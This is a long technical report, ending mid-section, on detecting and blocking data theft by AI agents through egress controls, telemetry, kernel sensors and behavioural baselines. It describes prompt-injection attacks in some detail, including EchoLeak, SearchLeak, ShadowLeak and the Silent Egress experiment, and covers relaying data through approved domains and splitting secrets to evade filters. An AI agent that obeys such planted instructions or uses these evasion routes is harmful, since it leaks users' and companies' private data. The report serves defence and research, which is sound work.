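The CNAPP in Ben Naim's own scenario raises an alert about a live outbound connection. A check of settings could not have produced that alert, which counts against the claim that a CNAPP covers only configuration. The suites on sale in 2026 do more, including keeping inventories of AI systems. Palo Alto Networks' *AI assets* describes an inventory of agents, datasets, models, the endpoints that serve them and the software packages behind them, with the permissions and types of data connected to each asset. The company's *AI-SPM Update* explains that it also uses cloud logs to count how often each model has run in the past 30 days,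 so even this posture tool reads some activity.

In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe finding applications at Datadog, their employer, that contacted model providers directly. An inventory drawn from gateway traffic would have missed these applications, and a DLP check at a gateway like PayPal's would have missed the data they sent. The team also found that the inventory showed what an agent could access but not how it had used that access in a given session.

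Google's cloud security suite has detectors specifically for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that records activity while the agent runs, and a second set of detectors that read audit logs, including database logs. The log detectors report, for example, an agent that copies company data to a table outside the organisation or exports a database to a public storage bucket. All the detectors are still in preview and cover only agents on Google's runtime, and the watcher can take up to a minute to start. None clearly matches the support agent's theft, which consisted of an ordinary query and an email. Most look for actions that are suspicious in any agent, such as opening a remote shell, rather than departures from one agent's normal behaviour.

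Wiz comes closer to what ARMO sells. In March 2026 it announced a platform for AI applications, which Security Boulevard's *Wiz Launches AI-APP to Tackle ‘New Anatomy’ of Cyber Risk* (2026) called a significant evolution of the CNAPP market. According to Wiz's *AI Runtime Threat Detection*, Wiz monitors the model's inputs and outputs, the agent's actions on its host, and its use of cloud identities and APIs. Wiz also advertises detection of drift from established baselines. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* advertises real-time blocking of exfiltration. These are suppliers' descriptions, with no detection rates or false-positive rates, so they establish that the features exist but not that they work. A buyer comparing such a suite with a separate behavioural product should ask whether the suite records each agent's queries and tool calls and compares them with that agent's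 own history.

A posture tool's coverage can also change with the licence. On 1 July 2026, Microsoft moved agent-level discovery, posture checks and threat detection for agents built on its Foundry platform out of Defender for Cloud, its CNAPP, and into a separate product, Agent 365. Defender for Cloud still finds Foundry accounts and projects, but no longer the individual agents in them. Miller (2026) notes in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* that the move raises customers' costs. Companies already using Agent 365 also had to recreate their blocking rules, because the old ones stopped blocking on 1 July.

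## Egress monitoring and control: where the data is going

Even with tight permissions, an agent can still access the data it needs for its work. To take that data, an outside attacker usually has to make the agent connect to another computer, and the company can check where the connection goes. The company does not need to recognise the data to do this, so the check works as well on a prose summary as on a raw record. The check fails when the data leaves through a destination the company has approved, or when the agent's traffic never crosses the company's network.

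### One request, step by step

Suppose the support agent runs in its company's own part of Amazon's cloud and needs to look up a parcel on a courier's website. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* describes a network that controls such requests. Applications sit in separate private networks, called virtual private clouds, which send all their internet traffic through one central firewall. An agent's traffic takes the same path as any other program's. The guidance explains what each component does but not how much it catches, because AWS, which sells them all, reports no tests of them.

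The agent's software first looks up the courier's network address through a DNS resolver. A DNS firewall checks the courier's domain name against a blocklist or an allowlist and can refuse the lookup. Lookups through Amazon's resolver don't pass through the central firewall, so they need this separate filter. A lookup can also carry data out, encoded in the domain name, as happened in SalesBleed. If a program uses a different resolver, its queries bypass the DNS firewall, so the central firewall has to filter them.

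The software then opens a connection, and the central firewall can read its source, destination, port and size. HTTPS encrypts the request, but the opening message normally names the server unencrypted, so AWS can filter by domain without decrypting the traffic. But the sender writes that name, and AWS warns that it can be false. This matters most for agents that can run code, since an agent with only a simple web tool does not control the opening message.

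To read the rest of the request, the firewall has to decrypt it. It answers the agent in the courier's place, using a certificate that it generates and that the agent's machine must be set up to trust. It then decrypts the request, applies its rules, encrypts the request again and forwards it to the courier. It also compares the courier's certificate with the server name and drops the connection if they do not match. Rules can then use the full web address and the contents of the request, for example to allow parcel lookups but not file uploads to the same courier.

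A proxy can also apply such rules. The agent's software sends its request to the proxy, which opens the outside connection for the agent. AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?* describes three sets of rules. The first runs before the name lookup and can use the requested domain and the account and network the request came from. The second runs before the request goes out and can use the resolved address, the port, the path and the method (whether the request fetches or submits something). The third applies to the response. With HTTPS, the proxy can read the path and method only if it decrypts the traffic. AWS's *Pre-requisites* describes the proxy as a public preview and explains that each workload has to be configured to use it. The firewall should therefore block direct connections, or software that ignores the setting will bypass the proxy.

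When the agent saves a file to S3, Amazon's storage service, the traffic can stay inside Amazon's network by going through a private endpoint instead of the internet. Attackers can rent S3 storage too, so a rule that allows all S3 traffic is too broad. The endpoint can have its own access policy, and AWS's example policy denies every S3 operation unless the storage belongs to the company's organisation. This policy checks who owns the storage, not who can read it, so an agent could still copy customer records into a company folder that is open to the public. AWS therefore offers a separate tool that looks for storage shared with outsiders.

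| Control | What it can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| DNS firewall | The name the workload looks up | The request that follows |
| Firewall without decryption | Addresses, ports, sizes, times and the stated server name | The path and contents |
| Firewall with decryption | The whole request and response | Whether the recipient should have the data |
| Proxy | The domain and the source network and account; the path and method if it decrypts | The contents, unless it decrypts |
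| Private endpoint policy | The identity, the operation and who owns the target | The contents of the file |

The support agent's email carries the stolen data through an approved mail gateway. Even if the firewall decrypted the email, it would struggle, like DLP, to recognise a summary of that data. The email's size is easier to use, because the firewall could detect a message far larger than the agent's usual ones without decrypting it, if the mail tool opens a new connection for each message. Upwind, which sells runtime detection, recommends this form of behavioural detection in *Silent Data Bleed*, with alerts on changes in size for each workload based on network records.

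Egress rules can also stop applications from bypassing a gateway such as PayPal's by contacting model providers directly. Upwind describes how this can happen when a software library defaults to OpenAI's service because somebody forgot to set the intended one. If the firewall lets only the gateway contact model providers, those calls fail and the owner has to fix the setting.

AWS advises companies to block only what is confirmed or very likely to be harmful and to monitor the rest. It suggests starting with DNS filtering and its threat detection service, then adding endpoint policies and the central firewall. It recommends giving agents access to the specific addresses they need instead of broad categories. This is practical for an agent that uses one courier and one mail gateway, but much less practical for a research agent that has to open pages across the web.

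### What decryption breaks

Turning on decryption immediately interrupts some traffic. AWS's firewall can decrypt a connection only if it takes part from the start, so it drops any connections already open within the scope of the new rule. Programs that do not trust the firewall's certificate will also fail to connect.

AWS's *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations* lists other incompatibilities. The firewall cannot inspect QUIC, a newer and faster transport for web traffic, so the company has to block it or set its applications to use the older transport. If the opening message hides the server name, as a recent privacy extension allows, the firewall closes the connection. It can handle WebSockets, long-lived connections that chat applications often use, over HTTP/1.1 but drops them over HTTP/2. It can inspect mail connections that are encrypted from the start, but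 not those that begin unencrypted and switch with the StartTLS command. The mail server's configuration may therefore determine whether a company can read its support agent's emails at the firewall.

A company can exempt traffic that breaks when decrypted, but it then can't read what is sent to the exempted destinations. Microsoft's *Understanding implications when using network intermediation* asks for a large exemption, strongly advising customers not to decrypt traffic to Microsoft 365, its office software. Copilot, the assistant in that software, relies on WebSockets and can stop working when a network device interferes with them. Microsoft also says that decryption adds virtually no security because it already manages the traffic, and recommends treating the traffic as trusted. The warning about disruption is well founded, but the security argument is weaker because EchoLeak and SearchLeak,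 described below, both sent data out through services that Microsoft runs.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress*, by researchers at eBay, tested several network controls against a hijacked agent. In the test, a user asks the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetches the page and adds its title, description, text and link labels to the model's input. One of these contains a planted instruction to make a web request that includes a secret from the agent's context. The researchers ran the server receiving these requests and counted what arrived.

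They placed the instruction in each of the four parts of the page, let the agent reach the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. The model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model.

The agent contacted the collecting server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those, the final answer looked harmless, so a filter on answers would have missed nearly all of them. Redirects made almost no difference. Splitting the data across several requests lowered the success rate from 238 of 240 runs (99%) to 185 of 240 (77%), probably because a small model struggles to follow a longer instruction.

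The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by putting the secret directly in the model's context and giving the model a minimal system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so the 88.1% is not an estimate for agents in use. They suggest that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test any. Alizadeh and colleagues measured much lower success rates on a different task, which is a reason to doubt that the high figure generalises.

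The paper also reports a false-positive rate of zero, since the agent never contacted the collecting server in 120 runs on harmless pages. But none of those pages mentioned that server, so the agent had no reason to contact it. The result shows that the planted instructions caused the leaks, but not how often an egress rule would block an agent's legitimate requests. A company needs to know that before it turns on such a rule.

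### Comparing the defences

The researchers then tested defences against one version of the attack, which placed the instruction in the page's text and used a single request with no redirect. They ran each condition 30 times.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| Hardened system prompt | 20 | 20 (66.7%) |
| Delimiters around web content | 30 | 30 (100%) |
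| Hardened prompt and delimiters | 17 | 17 (56.7%) |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Suspicious-address filter | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt told the model to follow only the user and to treat web content as data. Delimiters, which are tags marking where the untrusted text begins and ends, had no effect alone. The difference between 20 and 17 leaks is too small to show that adding them to the hardened prompt helped. With 30 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals for the leak rates are roughly 47% to 83% and 37% to 75%.

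The allowlist blocked every request, even though the model tried to send one in all 30 runs. It works outside the model, so it does not matter whether the model has been fooled. But the researchers chose a collecting domain that was clearly not on the list, so any working allowlist would have blocked every request. The test confirms that the block works, but it does not show how often an attacker could use a domain that is on the list. The list contained three company domains and example.com, so it would be of little use to an agent that has to summarise any page a user chooses. The experiment did not measure this loss of usefulness.

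The suspicious-address filter has a similar problem. It blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's own example of a collecting address. The paper calls this filter "redirect detection", but the test involved no redirects.

The results for the two content filters are harder to explain. Both filters checked requests after the model had written them, and the paper describes no way for the model to know about them. Yet the number of runs with an attempt fell from 30 to seven with the keyword filter and to none with the entropy filter. The researchers suggest that the model avoided the kind of text the entropy filter looks for when that filter was active, but a model cannot adapt to a filter it does not know about. For the keyword filter, they suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, but a reformatted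 secret would have passed the filter and reached the server, and none did. The set-up or the way of counting attempts may have differed between conditions.

The entropy filter therefore had nothing to block, so its 0% is not evidence that it works. Shannon entropy measures how varied the characters in a string are. Each different character contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is its share of the string, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions. Random keys score high because they rarely repeat a character. The filter blocked values longer than ten characters with an entropy above 4.0 bits. The paper's example of a secret has 20 characters, of which 14 occur once and two occur three times each. Its entropy is 14 × (1/20) × log₂(20) + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3), or about 3.85 bits, so the filter would have let it through if the model had sent it unchanged.

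### Why requests have to be joined

A filter that examines one request at a time can miss a secret spread over several. The split runs were meant to measure this with Leak@*k*, the share of runs in which any part of the secret appears in the first *k* requests. Leak@1 was 96.7% for single-request runs and 26.3% for split runs, which the paper presents as a 73% reduction in what a filter could find in one request.

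The paper also reports a Leak@3 of 15.8% for the split runs, which is impossible under its own definition. The first three requests include the first one, so every run that counts towards Leak@1 also counts towards Leak@3, and Leak@3 cannot be lower. The Leak@1 of 26.3% is also surprisingly low, since the definition counts any fragment of the secret and 77% of the split runs sent at least one request. Either the measurement missed short fragments, or many of the requests contained no part of the secret. The paper doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived. It also never ran the content filters on split transfers, so its claim that splitting defeats simple DLP is plausible but untested.

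Joining requests is useful regardless of these figures, because it can reveal data split across several requests. If an agent sends the test card number from the DLP example, 5555 5555 5555 4444, in four requests of four digits each, a card rule that needs all 16 digits does not fire on any of them. If the monitor groups the requests from one session by destination and joins the values in order, it recovers the full number and the card rule fires. The monitor can also add up how much each session has sent to each destination, which works even when it cannot put the pieces back in order.

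Joining requests requires knowing which ones came from the same session. A firewall normally identifies traffic by the machine it came from, but one machine may run many agent sessions at once, so the agent's software or the proxy has to label each request with its session. The eBay researchers recommend joining requests across a session and limiting how many a session may send, but they tested neither. An allowlist doesn't need the labels because it blocks each of the four requests separately if the destination is not on the list.

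### When an approved service passes the data on

An allowlist prevents data theft only if data sent to an approved domain stays with the domain's owner. Some approved services can send data elsewhere because they fetch any web address a user gives them, for instance to show a preview. If that address belongs to an attacker and contains private data, the service delivers the data to the attacker.

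*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a vulnerability that researchers at Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato, found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. Its answer then includes an image whose web address contains private data from the conversation, and the employee's browser automatically tries to load the image.

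Microsoft guarded against this with a content security policy on Copilot's web page, an allowlist of domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and Teams had a service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The researchers also found a SharePoint service that did the same, although it required the employee to accept an invitation first.

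Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's fix to May, a month before the public announcement. Nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented such an attack. The policy belonged to Microsoft's page, so customers could not edit it. A company that decrypted its employees' traffic could in principle have noticed an unfamiliar address inside a request to Teams, but only with a rule to check for one, and Microsoft advises against decrypting this traffic.

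The same kind of flaw appeared again a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as instructions: it searched the employee's mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished writing, by which time the browser had already loaded the image. This time the approved domain was Bing, whose image search fetched the attacker's address from Microsoft's own servers, where the browser's policy did not apply.

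Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Fixing the Teams service had closed one relay but left the others open. Varonis, which sells data security, advises companies to review every approved domain that fetches user-supplied URLs. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as critical, although the flaw scores a moderate 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The notice records no known exploitation.

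Companies can apply Varonis' advice to their own firewalls and proxies. A rule that approves one path on a domain is safer than one that approves the whole domain, because a preview service usually has a different path from the service the agent needs. Checking the path of an HTTPS request requires decrypting it. Every redirect also needs to be checked, since an approved site may forward the agent to an unapproved one.

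OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that a list of trusted sites is not enough, partly because of redirects and partly because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address against an index of public web addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. If not, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or asks the user first. An address that an agent has just built to hold Dana Whitlock's card number would not be in the index, even if its domain were well known.

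The check covers only data in the web address, not data in an email or an uploaded file. OpenAI publishes no figures on how many leaks the check stops or how often it interrupts harmless browsing. New or personal addresses, such as a link to a customer's own order, would presumably trigger a warning.

### Agents on the provider's servers

The AWS design works because the agent runs inside the company's network. Many companies instead use agents that run on a provider's servers, where the company has no firewall.

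ShadowLeak, a flaw that Radware (2025) disclosed in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, shows the consequence. The agent reads sources and then writes a report. In the attack, an employee connects it to a Gmail account and asks for a report on recent emails. One email contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and sends personal details from the mailbox to an outside server.

The employee's browser connects to OpenAI, whose servers connect to Gmail and to the attacker. Only the browser's connection crosses the company's network, and it carries an ordinary request and an ordinary report. Web gateways, browser policies and monitoring on the employee's computer therefore all miss the theft, as Radware's *ShadowLeak* points out. Decrypting the browser's connection would not help, since the stolen details need not appear in it. EchoLeak and SearchLeak were partly visible, because the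 employee's browser made the request to Teams or Bing and only the next step took place on Microsoft's servers.

Radware, which was developing a product to protect agents, reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. OpenAI has since applied its address check to Deep Research. When the agent is about to send a third party information it obtained in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This puts the control where the traffic is, but the provider decides how it works and what the customer can learn about it.

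A company that uses such an agent can still limit which mailboxes and folders it connects. It can also ask the provider for a company-specific allowlist and a record of every outside address the agent contacts. Without that record, the company's security team has no network evidence to examine after a leak.

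## Telemetry: what has to be recorded about an agent

A detector that looks for unusual behaviour needs more than network addresses. To detect the support agent's theft, it needs a record of which agent acted, in which session, with which tool and arguments, how many rows the database returned, how many bytes the agent sent, and where it sent them. Companies can collect this telemetry from four sources: traces written by the agent's own software, gateway logs, sensors in the operating system's kernel, and the cloud provider's audit logs.

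| Field | Framework trace | Gateway log | Kernel sensor | Cloud audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | ID, name, version | Calling application or account | Process | Account or role, sometimes the agent's ID |
| Session | Conversation ID | Only if the caller supplies one | Worked out from related activity | Rarely |
| Tool | Name | Name | Program that ran | Only if the tool is a cloud service |
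| Arguments | Optional | In the logged text | In the captured text | A few parameters at most |
| Rows returned | No standard field | Countable from the result | Only if the captured text includes them | Rarely |
| Bytes sent | No standard field | Measurable at a tool gateway | Measurable for each connection | Rarely |
| Destination | No standard field for tool calls | Visible at a tool gateway | Network address | Cloud resource |

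These entries describe what each source can record once a company has turned on the optional parts. The defaults record much less.

### Framework traces and gateway logs

An agent framework is the software that runs the loop of model requests and tool calls. It can write a trace, which is a timed record of each step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for the fields in a trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's ID, name and version and the conversation it is in. For tool calls, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name but makes the arguments and results optional, with a warning that they may be sensitive. Developers who want to record rows, bytes or destinations have to add their own fields.

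A trace also contains only the steps that someone has configured the software to report. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and asks developers to record those calls manually where automatic tracing misses them.

A model gateway like PayPal's can log tool calls even though it never handles them, because each call and its result pass through it as text. That log shows the call the model generated, which may differ from what the tool did. A tool gateway, which handles the calls, can measure rows and bytes directly.

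### How a kernel sensor reads an agent's traffic

The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs must make system calls to it to open a file, start another program or use the network. eBPF is a Linux technology that runs small programs inside the kernel when such events occur, without changing the kernel or the application.

A sensor built on eBPF follows an agent like this:

1. An administrator loads the sensor. The kernel first verifies that its programs will finish and will not access memory they shouldn't.
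2. The agent's software prepares a request to the model and passes it to an encryption library such as OpenSSL. A probe on the library's write function copies the text before the library encrypts it.
3. When the model's answer arrives, a probe on the read function copies it after decryption. The answer may contain a tool call.
4. The agent's software carries out the call. Probes on system calls record the programs it starts, the files it opens and the addresses it connects to.
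5. The sensor links these actions to the answer that led to them.
6. Ordinary software outside the kernel puts the fragments of text back together and stores the record.

Unlike a decrypting firewall, the sensor does not sit in the middle of the connection, so it needs no certificate and avoids the incompatibilities that come with one. But it depends on finding the right functions, so a program that uses a different encryption library needs different probes.

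Another reason to work in the kernel, given in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), is that a compromised agent has more difficulty tampering with code that runs outside its own process. This protection holds only if the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. *Agent-Warden* (2026) states that assumption explicitly, and treats the kernel as trusted but the agent framework as untrusted.

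### From AgentSight to AgentLoupe

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, August 2025) showed how such a sensor could link a model's output to a machine's actions. To make this link, AgentSight follows the tree of processes that the agent starts, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of an answer, and checks whether a file name, address or command from the answer reappears in a system call. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious activity.

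In one test, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent the machine's user-account file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model identified the attack. The test covered only one injection, and Zheng and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate. The sensor increased the running time of three coding workloads, each run three times, by an average of 2.9%.

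AgentSight's clues can fail if an agent leaves something for another program to use. For example, a hijacked agent might create a scheduled job and exit. When the system's scheduler runs the job an hour later, the time window has closed, and the scheduler is not part of the agent's process tree.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each independent prompt a number and labelling the process that sent it with that number. Child processes inherit the label, as do any files a labelled process writes and any process that later opens or runs those files. Network connections carry labels in a similar way. In the example, the scheduler picks up the label when it opens the job file, so an investigator can trace the job back to the original prompt.

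Labels can spread until nearly everything on the machine has one. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also blocks some transfers between sessions, but keeps a record of them.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on a scheduled job and on a planted instruction that one session saved to a file and a later session followed. AgentLoupe traced both to their origin. They argue that AgentSight would have failed in both cases, which follows from its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

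They did compare the two tools' speed, using Claude Code, a coding agent, on three workloads with five runs each:

| Workload | No sensor | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Time added by AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 23.00 s | 23.40 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |

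With labels turned off, AgentLoupe added 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1% overhead. The paper suggests that compiling keeps the overhead of labels low, but by these figures labels account for essentially all of the 7.7%. The −0.1% is noise, since a sensor can't make a compiler faster. The paper reports only averages, so it is hard to judge how noisy the other figures are, especially since the number of model requests varied between runs.

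The larger gap is the lack of accuracy measurements. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach related activity. Labels could spread too far through a log file that many programs read, and they could miss related activity that passes through shared memory, which AgentLoupe does not follow. Bao and colleagues also have not measured the accuracy of the language model that reviews the traces, or tested the system on attack benchmarks or on agents other than Claude Code and OpenClaw.

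The paper describes no way to pass labels between machines either. If the support agent copied customer records to a wiki on another server, the label would not follow them. Kernel sensors seem most useful for agents that run code, since a shell command can do things that no framework trace records. The support agent only queries a database and sends email, so a tool gateway would supply more of the fields than kernel sensors, with less effort.

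### What the clouds record by default

A company that hosts its own agent can use all four sources. With a managed agent, which runs on the provider's servers, the customer cannot install a kernel sensor and depends on the records the provider makes available. The main cloud providers leave many of these records off by default.

| Service | Recorded by default | Recorded only after a customer turns it on |
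|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Standard model calls: caller, time and model | Calls to agents and knowledge bases; prompts and answers |
| Google's Agent Platform | Administrative changes, including new agent memories | Model calls, session events, memory retrieval and code execution; prompts and answers |
| Microsoft Foundry | Request and token counts | Logs of individual requests |

The sample log entry for a model call in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the account, network address and model, but not the prompt. For streamed answers, CloudTrail adds a second entry with the number of tokens. If the 2,400 stolen customer records took 100 bytes each, they would add roughly 60,000 tokens to the next prompt, at about four characters per token. A jump in the token count could therefore reveal the theft even in the default log, provided the agent streams its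 answers. A detector that counts the second entry as another call will overstate the agent's activity.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*, Google always logs administrative changes, but customers have to turn on logging of data access, except for BigQuery, its data warehouse. By default, the logs show that an agent saved a memory but not that a later session retrieved it, which is the step that could expose one user's data to another.

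Logs of prompts and answers also have gaps. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that its log covers only one of the endpoints through which applications can call models. Google Cloud lets customers save money by logging only a sample of requests. A 10% sample is adequate for usage statistics but not for detecting the theft of a single table, because nine in ten requests go unrecorded.

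Long prompts can also exceed a log's limits. The 2,400 records would make a prompt of at least 240 KB. AWS stores anything over 100 KB as a separate file, so a search of the main log would miss the text, though the entry still contains the token count. Microsoft's API gateway splits the text into pieces of 32 KB, up to a total of 2 MB, according to *Generative AI in Azure for the Generalist* on the practitioner's blog Journey of the Geek. AgentLoupe cuts off each captured piece of traffic at about 128 KB and marks it as incomplete. For an agent that normally handles short tickets, that mark alone would be worth an alert.

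Microsoft 365 Copilot is a managed service that keeps fairly detailed records by default. If an organisation has auditing on, these include who used Copilot, which agent was involved, which files and emails it accessed, their sensitivity labels, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in any of them. The record identifies each message but omits its text, and Microsoft describes the field for message size as "currently not used". A customer therefore cannot tell from this record that an answer was 35 times longer than usual.

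Agents that companies build in Copilot Studio have similar records, with the conversation text stored separately. Microsoft excludes some channels from logging and can record sessions only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence. Customers who write to a support agent would not normally have this licence, so a company should check that their sessions appear in the log.

### One session of the support agent

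A useful record of the theft could be short. In the example below, the session number, agent version, tool names and most of the times are invented, and the rest follows Ben Naim's scenario.

**Session 4417, support agent, version 12**

| Time | Tool | Target | Rows returned | Bytes sent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read ticket | Tickets table | 1 | – | – |
| 10:02:13 | Query database | Customer table | 2,400 | – | – |
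| 10:02:21 | Send email | Mail gateway | – | 28,000 | Outside address, not the ticket's author |

All three departures from the agent's normal behaviour are visible without any text from the ticket or the email. None of the four sources directly supplies the fact in the last column, so the mail tool has to compare the recipient with the address on the ticket when it sends the message. It can then discard both addresses and store only the result.

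The three rows also need to share a session number. Every session uses the same database account, and the mail gateway may be able to identify only the mail tool. The agent's software should therefore attach the number to each tool call and model request. In AWS's log of prompts and answers, the only place for it is an optional field that the caller fills in. Without a shared number, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is manageable at 40 emails a day but unreliable when hundreds of sessions overlap.

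### Prompt logs as a target

A full prompt log is another copy of the data the company is trying to protect. Once the support agent has read Dana Whitlock's record, the log contains it too. Agents often resend the whole conversation with each request, so one session may add her record to the log several times. Developers who can't access the customer table may be able to read the log, and a thief who copies the log gets data from many sessions at once.

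For these reasons, and because of storage costs, OpenTelemetry advises tracing tools not to record prompts and answers by default. Google Cloud requires an extra role to view data-access logs in their default location, but if a company copies them to its own store, anyone with access to that store can read them. Some logs also leave the company. If the customer consents, Google Cloud shares prompts and answers from certain advanced models with the model's developer, so that the developer can look for abuse. AgentSight and AgentLoupe send their traces to a language model for review, so if an outside provider runs that model, customer data leaves the company that way too.

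A company can avoid much of this by storing only names, sizes and hashes, which can be enough to raise an alert, as in the session record above. Hashes also let a detector recognise a repeated recipient or an identical file without storing either in readable form. But a plain hash offers little protection for a value that an attacker can guess. If the attacker knows the first six digits of a 16-digit card number, the Luhn check determines the last digit, so only nine digits are unknown. An ordinary computer can hash all billion possibilities within minutes. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that the company stores elsewhere, prevents this.

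Investigators need more data than the detector does, because with only sizes and hashes they cannot read the planted instruction, establish what the email disclosed, or decide whether a large message was a legitimate report. The best compromise is probably to record names and sizes for every session and keep the text separately, encrypted, for a short period that an alert can extend. Copilot Studio already separates the text from the names and sizes, and Microsoft lets customers set the text's retention period to zero days.

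A short retention period works for the support agent's theft, which a manager noticed within forty minutes. It works less well for slow leaks, because someone may open a shared page weeks after the agent wrote to it, when the session text has already been deleted. The company would then know that the agent had read 2,400 rows, but not which customers they belonged to. Storing the customer number of each returned row would let the company work out whom to notify, and the numbers reveal little to anyone without access to the customer table.

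## Behavioural baselines: deciding what is abnormal

The agent had permission to take each of the three actions in the session record above. They look suspicious only when compared with earlier sessions. Software builds the baseline for that comparison by observing an agent during ordinary work.

Each agent needs its own baseline. Ben Naim contrasts a sales assistant that emails fifty prospects a day with a support agent that emails three escalations. Applying the sales assistant's limit to the support agent would allow far too many emails, while doing the reverse would stop the sales assistant from working.

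### Scoring the support agent

The table compares the theft with the 21 days before it. The agent sent 40 emails a day, or 840 over that period, with an assumed one email per session. The usual row count, recipients and hand-overs are additions to Ben Naim's scenario.

| Feature | Ordinary sessions | The theft | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables read | Tickets | Tickets and customers | Novelty | New in 840 sessions |
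| Rows returned | 1 | 2,400 | Distance from usual size | 2,400 times the largest |
| Tool order | Read ticket, write response, send email | Read ticket, query customers, send email | Probability of the sequence | 0.02%, against 99% for the usual order |
| Message size | 200 to 800 bytes | 28,000 bytes | Distance from usual size | 35 times the largest |
| Destination | The ticket's author | Somebody else | Novelty | New in 840 sessions |
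| Hand-overs | None | None | New link in a graph | No alert |

A novelty check keeps a list of what the agent has used and reports anything it uses that isn't on the list. A new item is stronger evidence of abnormal behaviour when the history is longer. If the agent had a legitimate reason to read the customer table in a share *p* of its sessions, the chance of seeing no such session in 840 would be (1 − *p*)^840. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/840, or 0.36%. So a history of 840 sessions with no reads of the table is consistent, at 95% confidence, with legitimate reads in up to 0.36% of sessions, which is one a week.

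A novelty check must also track the right item. It does not help to track the mail gateway, which is never new, or customers' addresses, which are nearly always new. It is better to track how the recipient relates to the ticket, which the mail tool can record.

For sizes, the detector measures how far a value lies from the usual range. Sizes tend to be skewed, so it makes sense to work with their logarithms. Suppose a typical email has 400 bytes, and the range from 200 to 800 bytes covers three standard deviations on either side. Each standard deviation then multiplies the size by about 1.26, and the 28,000-byte email lies 18 standard deviations above the typical size. It is 35 times as large as the largest ordinary email, which is a gap of about one and a half orders of magnitude rather than the two that Ben Naim states, but still large enough to trigger an alert.

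Such scores are poor guides to probability. A reply of 1,600 bytes, perhaps because the agent pasted in the refund policy, would score 6. Under a normal curve that should happen about once in a billion emails, but support desks send long replies more often than that. A company should therefore set the threshold from the scores of its own harmless emails. For row counts, the table uses the ratio to the largest value seen, because if every ordinary query returns one row, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined.

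To score the order of tool calls, the detector counts how often one action followed another and turns the counts into probabilities. It adds one to every count so that a step missing from the history gets a small probability instead of zero. With five possible next actions, the probability of writing a response after reading a ticket is 841/845, or 99.5%, and the probability of querying the customer table instead is 1/845, or 0.12%. The history contains no record of what follows such a query, so each of the five actions gets 20%. Multiplying 0.12% by 20% gives the 0.02% in the table.

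Almost all of that improbability comes from the new table. Ben Naim counts the new table and the unfamiliar order as two of his three signals, but they are largely the same evidence. The missing response is more independent evidence, because the agent had written a response before each of its 840 emails.

Hand-overs form a graph, with agents as nodes and hand-overs as links. Two conditions are reasons for an alert: a link between agents that have never worked together, and an unusually large amount of context passed over an existing link. Ben Naim points out that the sensor must understand the software that coordinates the agents, because network traffic alone does not show which agent delegated which task. This check does not help detect the theft here, because the support agent stole the data itself.

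### How TraceAegis learns a routine

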